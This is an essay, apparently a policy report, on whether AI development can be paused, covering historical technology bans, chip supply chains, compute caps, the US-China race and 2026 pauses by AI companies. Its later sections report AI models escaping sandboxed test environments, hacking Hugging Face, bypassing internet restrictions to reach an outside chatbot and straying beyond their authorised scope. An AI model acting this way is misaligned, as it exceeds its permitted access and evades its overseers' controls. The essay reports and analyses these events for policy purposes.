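The opposite bias is just as serious. Anyone who looks for examples of restraint will find them and leave out the times it failed. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years and not to use shells whose purpose was to spread poison gas. Within twenty years, armies had bombed cities from the air and gassed each other on a huge scale. Neither collection gives such failures equal space, or set out to, and without them nobody can calculate how often restraint succeeds. If all 160 of Maas's candidates held up, the success rate would be 80 per cent out of 200 dangerous and tempting technologies, but only 1.6 per cent out of 10,000. A fairer test would start with old lists of technologies that people found both tempting and alarming, drawn up before anyone knew the outcome, and count how often restraint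 succeeded.

The strongest version of determinism holds that people always build what is valuable. One good exception is enough to refute it, and nuclear power in Italy is one. A forecast about general AI also requires knowing how often such exceptions occur, or at least finding a close precedent.

For *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years and found about forty. He concludes that bans are rare and hard to enforce, and that in effect they only delay a technology, because what one country bans will thrive in another. He also found that bans have become shorter as technological change has sped up.

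That last finding may be an illusion, because his chart includes only bans that have ended. Suppose that in every century half of all bans last ten years and half last two hundred. All the bans that began in 1500 would be over by now, and they would have lasted 105 years on average. Of those that began in 1950, only the ten-year bans would have ended, so the chart would show an average of ten years. Bans would appear to have become much shorter even though their lengths had not changed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which is more than fifty years old, could not appear on such a chart because it is still in force.

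His other point, that a ban fails if the technology flourishes elsewhere, is sounder. That is the right standard for general AI if its dangers cross borders. By that standard, most of the cases in this section have failed or are unfinished. Restraint on human cloning and mirror bacteria has held everywhere, as far as anyone knows, and restraint on heritable editing has held nearly everywhere.

Kelly and Maas also disagree about how long Japan restricted firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, an example both cite. Kelly says the restrictions lasted a century, and Maas says 250 years. Some historians doubt that the restrictions were a real ban, since villagers kept large numbers of guns for hunting and for scaring animals off their crops.

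### Lovely's case and the reply to it

Garrison Lovely drew on this kind of history in a 2025 essay for the *Guardian*. He argues that technology is the product of deliberate human choices, and that although powerful forces motivate those choices, people have shaped them before and can do so again. He concludes that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". He had become more demanding by July 2026, when he called the AI industry's largest open letter so far a welcome step that did not go far enough, under the headline "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence".

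The usual reply is that none of the precedents was as tempting as AI. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a forum post that uses nuclear power as a model for AI, argues that AI brings returns sooner. A nuclear power station may take ten years to build, while a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians who regulate AI will be taking away benefits that people can already see. Maas agrees that AI differs from the precedents. He thinks that past restraint was easier when a technology needed a long, uncertain programme with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

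General AI would also be useful to every industry and ministry, whereas a ban on cloning affected only a few entrepreneurs. Most of the restraint in this history relied on a substitute, and general AI has no good one if Barnett and colleagues are right that tools which only assist people cannot match it. In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Drago proposes creating a substitute, an AI equivalent of renewable energy that would transform society but leave people in charge. This is the right thing to look for, though whether anyone can build it is an open question.

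Inspection is also harder for AI, because, as AI Impacts observes, anyone who starts to build a nuclear power station is soon noticed, which is not true of a forbidden training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on tracking the chips, which is feasible largely because so few companies can make them. It would also prohibit some kinds of AI research, because better algorithms would weaken any limit on computing power, but none of the successful precedents in this section involved policing ideas on that scale.

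The closest precedent is discouraging. As the draft treaty notes, the United States used its arms export rules to restrict the private development and use of cryptography until 1996. Cryptography, like AI, is software that anyone can copy. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. The government gave up most of the controls once companies wanted encryption for internet commerce, so therules delayed the technology, but not for very long. The comparison is imperfect, because an encryption program runs on any laptop, whereas training a frontier model takes a building full of specialised chips.

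Partial success would also help less with general AI, since even one system might be too many. AI Impacts contrasts this with nuclear power, where half as many stations mean about half the danger. The norms and rules on gene editing didn't prevent He Jiankui's experiment, but it harmed at most a few families. Norms and rules that worked only as well for general AI would still be inadequate.

All of this makes general AI harder to hold back than anything in the table, but the reply omits one point in favor of Lovely's side. The people in the AI Impacts cases gave up benefits for the sake of others, whereas AI developers also have a selfish reason to be careful, as Barnett pointed out to Sharpe. Nixon could give up germ weapons without caring about Soviet citizens, because the germs might blow back over his own troops. But he and his advisers already believed the weapons were unreliable, whereas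 many AI developers believe they can control what they build.

Lovely's history therefore supports the case for slowing AI development better than the case for stopping it. Societies have delayed valuable technologies for decades and kept dangerous ones from spreading widely, sometimes at great expense. The only precedents for the permanent halt he now wants involve technologies that few people wanted, and most of those halts are less than thirty years old.

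## Who is able to build frontier AI and whether states are racing

A ban is easier to keep when few people could break it. In 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 projects, across 37 countries, that aimed to build general AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the count and expect some developers to gamble on superintelligence without making it safe first. But anyone can aim to build general AI, and few of those 72 projects could afford to train a frontier model today.

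The argument from competition assumes that enough developers could carry on if others stopped. It usually also assumes that the United States and China are already racing to build general AI.

### From lithography machines to frontier models

Chip factories use light to print patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, about €240 million each, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) adds that its customers expect demand to exceed supply until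 at least 2028. The Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) puts ASML's output of standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026, up from 44 the year before.

The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the AI chip working. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory on a large scale.

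A developer then has to put the chips in a data centre. The campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold the equivalent of more than 300,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and is designed to use about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. So perhaps only five American companies can train a model at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), with a similar number of Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, close behind.

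A supply chain this narrow gives governments a few places to intervene. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States agreed to stop supplying a country, that country would probably need many years to make comparable chips. But a cutoff would not affect the chips that companies already own, which will work for years.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer who cannot afford the Abilene campus can start from someone else's model. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and train it further, and no government can recall the copies. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

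The lag is longer in some kinds of work, such as cybersecurity, where an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with tests whose questions are secret, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. The post also cautions that private tests can overstate the gap, because a tester may rent an open model from a company that runs it badly.

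Even with a lag of eight months, somebody would probably publish a model as good as today's best within a year or so if every closed developer stopped today. Going further would be harder, because the followers would have to find the next improvements themselves and pay for the computers to test them.

### China's chips

Chinese companies are the most likely to continue if American ones stopped, but they are short of chips. ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, because the Dutch government won't license the export. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which TSMC first mass-produced in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produced two million of them in 2026, they would provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. If Huawei doubled production in 2027,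 the figure would fall to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is growing faster.

The figure of two million looks high. The Russian article *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) reports figures from the research company IDC showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, which was 28 per cent of the market by number of chips, compared with Nvidia's 34 per cent. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that wants tight export controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, so these market shares understate Nvidia's lead.

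Access to memory also limits Huawei. American rules bar the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory from selling it to China, and as of November 2026 no Chinese manufacturer can produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT is reportedly making trial batches, and Huawei ships memory of its own design without saying who makes it.

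China makes up some of its shortfall in chips by smuggling and renting them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies can also legally rent chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that the total available to China will grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. The institute expects rented chips to supply 2.8 million of the 8.8 million, and American designs to account for about 65 per cent of the total, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (in Russian).

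China could therefore continue without the United States, but a large part of its compute depends on American permission or on American failure to enforce export rules. The US government could slow its own companies and China's at the same time, a possibility that discussions of unilateral restraint usually leave out. But China could retaliate, for example by restricting exports of rare earths, metals needed for chip-making equipment. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply and threatened such restrictions in October 2025.

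Export controls also encourage the growth of the Chinese chip industry, which will eventually make the controls useless. Nine of the eleven Chinese chip makers that IDC tracks increased their shipments over the year. Huawei executive Eric Xu concedes in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* that Chinese chips are less powerful than imported ones and that Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. But he points out that no foreign government can cut off the supply.

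### Aguirre's plan to limit compute

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses the narrow supply chain as the basis for a worldwide limit on AI. He thinks AI chips are easier to control than uranium, because a manufacturer can build the controls into them. A modern phone already refuses to run unapproved software and locks itself if its owner reports it stolen. AI chips could do similar things:

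- A chip could prove roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a signed message within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away.
- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- A chip could run only for as long as its licence allowed, so a regulator could turn off a model by not renewing the licence.

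Aguirre would first require developers to report how much compute their largest models use. Governments would then ban using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on a model, including training, or running it at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s working together. The 10²⁷ limit was higher than any model had reached when he proposed it in March 2025. Hardware has since grown so much that a campus the size of Abilene could perform that many operations in about six weeks.

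The caps are meant to stop superintelligence. Aguirre admits that unless they were quite low, they probably wouldn't prevent a general AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. To prevent that, he relies mainly on liability and licensing. A company whose system was highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence, and in some cases its executives could face criminal charges. He expects most companies to decide that such systems aren't worth the risk. Some might build them anyway if they thought the profits would be large enough.

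The plan also depends on the American and Chinese governments each deciding, for its own reasons, that it doesn't want superintelligence. China is very unlikely to accept chips that the US could switch off. As a partial answer, Aguirre suggests having several regulators share the power to issue licences. China would then have to build the same locks into Huawei's chips, and other countries would have to be able to check them.

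Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that any such agreement would fail because verification is nearly impossible. Developers can hide or falsify software and training data, and AI chips and open models are already all over the world. He is mostly writing about drones and other AI weapons. He is probably right about those, since a small country can run an existing model on a modest number of chips. Training a new frontier model still takes an enormous data centre, so his objection is weaker there, but it becomes more serious as training gets cheaper.

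### How long a compute limit would last

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute each year. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to reach a given score in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Aguirre cites a later study that found a 2.5-fold yearly improvement on the same task. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Amodei guessed fourfold a year.

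Suppose governments fix a limit, and general AI built with today's methods would need M times that limit. General AI would fit within the limit once efficiency had improved M-fold. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, this takes log M ÷ log g years.

| Compute that general AI would need today | Years the limit binds at threefold a year | Years it binds at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 | 1.3 |
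| 100 times the limit | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Nobody knows which row is right. If general AI needs less compute than the limit even now, the limit does nothing.

Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep up. Starting from 10²⁷ operations, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²⁴ after five years at threefold a year, which is somewhat more than Google used for PaLM in 2022. At sixfold a year, the limit would fall to 1.3 × 10²³, less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. About 120 H100s could do that much computation in a month, and fewer chips would be needed by then because chips keep getting faster. Inspectors would have to find small server rooms instead of monitoring power stations.

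This is the main objection to Aguirre's plan, and he accepts much of it. He writes that a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long" if efficiency at the frontier improves as fast as it did in image recognition. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. Aguirre answers that a temporary limit would still give people time to prepare, and that governments could later regulate models by their capabilities and risks.

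The table is probably too pessimistic about a real limit, because it assumes efficiency would improve as fast with the limit as without it. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, and a limit would prevent the largest ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the measured improvement appears only in large models and that small ones have improved far more slowly. If they are right, somebody with 120 hidden chips would see much less than the average improvement.

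China's position is evidence on the other side. According to the same Institute for Progress research, American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If Chinese developers could catch up only by waiting for better algorithms, they would be two and a half years behind if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and a year and a half behind if they became six times as efficient. The institute attributes much of the difference to distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. China rejects the American accusation that its companies do this aggressively and maliciously. The tests may also overstate Chinese models' abilities, and American companies may waste some of their extra compute. Whatever the explanation, China's chip shortage has held it back much less than the size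 of the shortage would suggest, at least while there has been a leader to copy.

### What the American government has done

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI. But private companies still do most American work on general AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, but most of its measures would help companies build data centres, get people to use AI and sell American technology to allies. A government could take these measures to dominate an industry even if it didn't care who built general AI first. Trump's own statement in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", was less specific.

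Export controls are harder to interpret as evidence of a race. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, as one would expect in a race. But in January 2026 the government made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously allowed. Exporters had to show that American buyers wouldn't face shortages, and customers had to let an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Meanwhile, members of Congress wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that these moves sent mixed signals about American aims. The House of Representatives has since passed a revised bill on renting, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), after an earlier one stalled in the Senate.

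Rendall and colleagues infer from the repeated loosening of chip export controls that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. It would have been strange for the United States to sell uranium to Germany in 1943, when it feared a German atomic bomb. Supporters of the chip sales could answer that they help the United States win slowly, by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips and funding Nvidia's research. But the officials who approved the sales cannot have believed that China was a few months from a decisive advantage.

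### What the Chinese government wants

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either general AI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, so the statement can sound like a bid for superintelligence or like ordinary industrial policy, depending on the translation.

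Later Chinese documents are mostly about using AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be oriented toward applications. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers factories, farms, schools and hospitals, and sets no date for general AI.

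Analysts who think Beijing does want general AI also have good evidence. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed in 2023 that China treat general AI as it had treated "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. His proposal closely resembles the American commission's call for a Manhattan Project, and both were only advice. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have argued that American observers focus too much on chatbots and miss Chinese work on other routes, such as AI that learns by acting in the physical world. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says general AI is his goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called general AI a certainty and said the company was aiming for superintelligence.

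A company's ambition isn't government policy, but the Chinese government can quickly make it policy. The two readings are also more compatible than their supporters suggest, because a country that puts AI in every factory gains money, engineers and demand for its own chips, all of which would help if it later decided to race.

Beijing's treatment of American chips is better evidence of whether it is racing than its documents are. After Washington blocked sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese officials pushed companies toward domestic suppliers. When Nvidia got permission to sell the H200, its first shipments to the region brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews. If the Chinese government expected the first country to reach general AI to rule the world within a few years, it would surely take every chip it could get. Its behaviour looks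 more like preparation for a long contest in which it doesn't want a rival to control its supplies. Chinese companies are in more of a hurry, since they still rent and smuggle American chips.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats to get the policies they wanted. They also point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

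The words "in public" matter, because the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years. A secret superintelligence project would need equipment that is harder to hide, but outsiders' estimates of how many chips China has are very uncertain. The low and high estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than the number the Abilene campus will hold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that this uncertainty is a reason for the American government to require cloud companies to identify their customers. Better counts would also help to verify a treaty.

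The triple risk in their paper's title is that the United States could lose a race, start a war or lose control of what it builds. The new part of their argument is that if China isn't racing yet, American talk of a race could lead it to start. The argument from competition would then become true because people had believed it.

Rendall and colleagues also answer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that America should build a healthy lead so that it could use some of that time to work on safety. His plan assumes that China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to use the lead that way. They doubt both assumptions. The lead may also be too small, since by the estimates above it is only about six months.

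Instead they recommend that the United States work on AI safety and share the results, even with China. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They say the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would make general AI safer if somebody builds it, but would not stop anyone from doing so. It could even speed up development, because a developer who trusts its controls has less reason to wait.

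The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to hold talks about AI, which suggests that neither regards an all-out race as settled policy. The fastest competition so far has been among a few American companies. The US government could slow all of them by law without China's consent.

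## Whether AI developers and governments have been able to pause under competition

The United States has not passed such a law, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work while rivals carried on. The simplest form of the argument from competition implies that this won't happen, because a developer that stops alone only falls behind. The two companies' conduct is more direct evidence than any experiment or war game, but only about the kinds of pause they chose.

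### Two open letters

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May Google said that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched xAI.

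OpenAI may have followed part of the pause without intending to. Altman said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and outsiders couldn't check what OpenAI was training instead.

The open letter's failure to bring about a pause is weak evidence that competition makes one impossible. Each laboratory would have had to stop without knowing whether the others would, so even one that preferred a joint pause might have kept going. Many developers also thought that GPT-4's successors would be safe enough, so they would have carried on even without rivals.

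The institute asked for more in October 2025, in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The ban would not affect existing AI, so it falls between Harris's two doors. No major government has adopted it.

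### OpenAI's stops in July and August

Most of the stops in 2026 concerned reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The model may earn the reward in a way its trainers didn't intend, such as by cheating on a test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of their recent trouble to the environments they use for this training.

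In July, the public learned that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Earlier models would stop at such a barrier and return to the user, but OpenAI had found that one of its newer models often kept looking for a way out.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

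Some experts told Fortune in July that the models may have crossed into a risk category in which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause. If they are right, OpenAI was partly obeying its own rule. That still counts against the argument that competition prevents companies from pausing, because a company that obeys such a rule to its own disadvantage is restraining itself.

OpenAI's other reason was its next model, Astra. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of OpenAI's policy, at which a model can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cybersecurity risks. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging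 Face, so here OpenAI was acting on test results, before the model had harmed anyone.

OpenAI says the stops brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It now also requires automatic monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools, which it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computing being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that extra computing for research, so OpenAI's competitive disadvantage continues after work resumes.

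They were also narrow, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes. It quotes Altman's remark in a TIME interview that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company shifted resources toward safety.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said it would release the model anyway, with tighter limits on its hacking abilities. Its best evidence for this decision was a test with tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did. Customers began getting access to Astra on 3 September.

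### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Any promise to pause also depends on being able to do so promptly. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from biographical clues. The company had meant to give it only a stored copy of the web, but when its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to a Chinese news site, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier the company had said that its teams were supposed to pause such activity if they couldn't clear it within 30 minutes.

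The damage was trivial compared with July's, but OpenAI's response was broader. On 25 September it announced a pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that restarting required proof that the gap was closed and further attempts to break the system. OpenAI also permanently abandoned the affected run. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept working.

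The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended its training pause on 1 October. Before then, the company had set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run, so the wider pause may have been shorter. The company says it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models. It doesn't mention pretraining, which needs no tools and may never have stopped.

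OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A rival that had decided to match the pause could have stayed paused for those three weeks, twice the length of the original pause, unless OpenAI had privately told it about the restart. This is a small example of why coordinated restraint needs verification even when nobody is cheating.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a model that is nearly ready to sell means giving up income, so in one way it shows more restraint than a short training pause. But a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so the decision need not slow progress toward general AI. The government's suspension of Fable 5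 in June had the same limitation.

### Anthropic's changed pledge and its own pauses

The best evidence for competitive pressure comes from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. It had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

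This closely matches the argument from competition, and it comes from a company that had strong reasons to resist that argument. It is also a bad rule for an industry. If every developer adopted it, nobody would pause in a close race, however dangerous the AI models looked, because nobody would have a significant lead. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, developers also take the fewest precautions when the race is close.

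Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than its reasoning suggested. That summer it reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got out of badly isolated test environments and reached real computer systems. At first it thought no broad pause was necessary. On 14 August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this statement with OpenAI's announcement four days later. But in a post of 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 千龙网.

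The two statements are compatible, since a company can shut down some training environments without pausing a whole model. Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it announced that it would delay its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. None of the stops announced earlier in the year had delayed pretraining, the most expensive stage.

| Who decided | When in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Rivals' releases around that time |
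|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–August | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), Muse Glimmer (Meta), Grok 4.6 (xAI) |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | The same attack and Astra's test results | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Probably under six weeks | The same three, and a test version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash |
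| Anthropic | August | Its models' escapes during tests | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI | 20 September–1 October | An agent's contact with an outside chatbot | Reinforcement learning and tool use with its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 4 Argon (Google) |
| OpenAI | Late September | A model that strayed beyond its authorised scope | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported | Gemini 4 Argon |
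| Anthropic | From 30 November | Wish to improve security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Too early to tell |

### How much the pauses cost

The companies stopped even though rivals released new models during nearly every stop. So the simplest version of the argument from competition, that nobody can hold back alone even briefly, is false.

A more careful believer in inevitability will say that developers can pause without dropping out of the competition, and that they expect to progress faster afterwards. That describes most of these stops well. OpenAI used its pauses to repair the equipment it needed for further training, and the first ended with the release of a stronger model. It also kept selling its existing models throughout. Its September pause began less than three weeks after it started releasing Astra, when it had a new product to sell and less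 need for another.

The pauses were short compared with the American lead over China. OpenAI disclosed the July attack in the week of July 20, so it probably paused its largest run for no more than about 39 days. Adding the 11-day pause in September gives about 50 days at most, roughly a quarter of the six and a half months by which Chinese developers trail. The true loss was smaller, because other work continued. A 50-day delay matters much more against American rivals, which seem to release something comparable every few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause. The pressure to restart therefore came mostly from other American companies.

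Commercial motives also worked both for and against restraint. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that their different approaches could put them on different release schedules. Investors dislike delays, but they are also unlikely to favour a company whose products break into other people's computers. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the restraint was probably self-protection, which Barnett would expect of developers who bear some of the damage themselves.

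Restraint motivated by self-interest is still real, but it is limited evidence of how developers would act in other cases. A developer has a stronger reason to fix a model that attacks its business partners than to give up a well-behaved model that might put millions of people out of work, or one whose dangers would appear only years later. No developer kept up a pause after a rival had clearly overtaken it. Such a case would be much better evidence that restraint can survive competition.

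None of these stops was permanent, so they don't refute Harris's claim about catastrophe. But the companies stopped after events that killed nobody, including one in which a chatbot told an agent that the capital of France is Paris. Developers can evidently respond to a warning long before a disaster like Chernobyl, at least if the warning comes from their own systems.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear power stations. A run would stop unless somebody could show a reason to continue it, which reverses the current default. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for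 AI, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. It would also be writing the documentation about its own models, so the proposal's value depends on how well people check it.

### Attempts to slow down together

A company would lose much less by slowing down if its rivals slowed down at the same time. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that Lovely thought too weak. Their signatures matter more than most because frontier AI depends on scarce specialists, but the letter is not binding.

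Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies.
2. The companies would coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Governments would cooperate across the world.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

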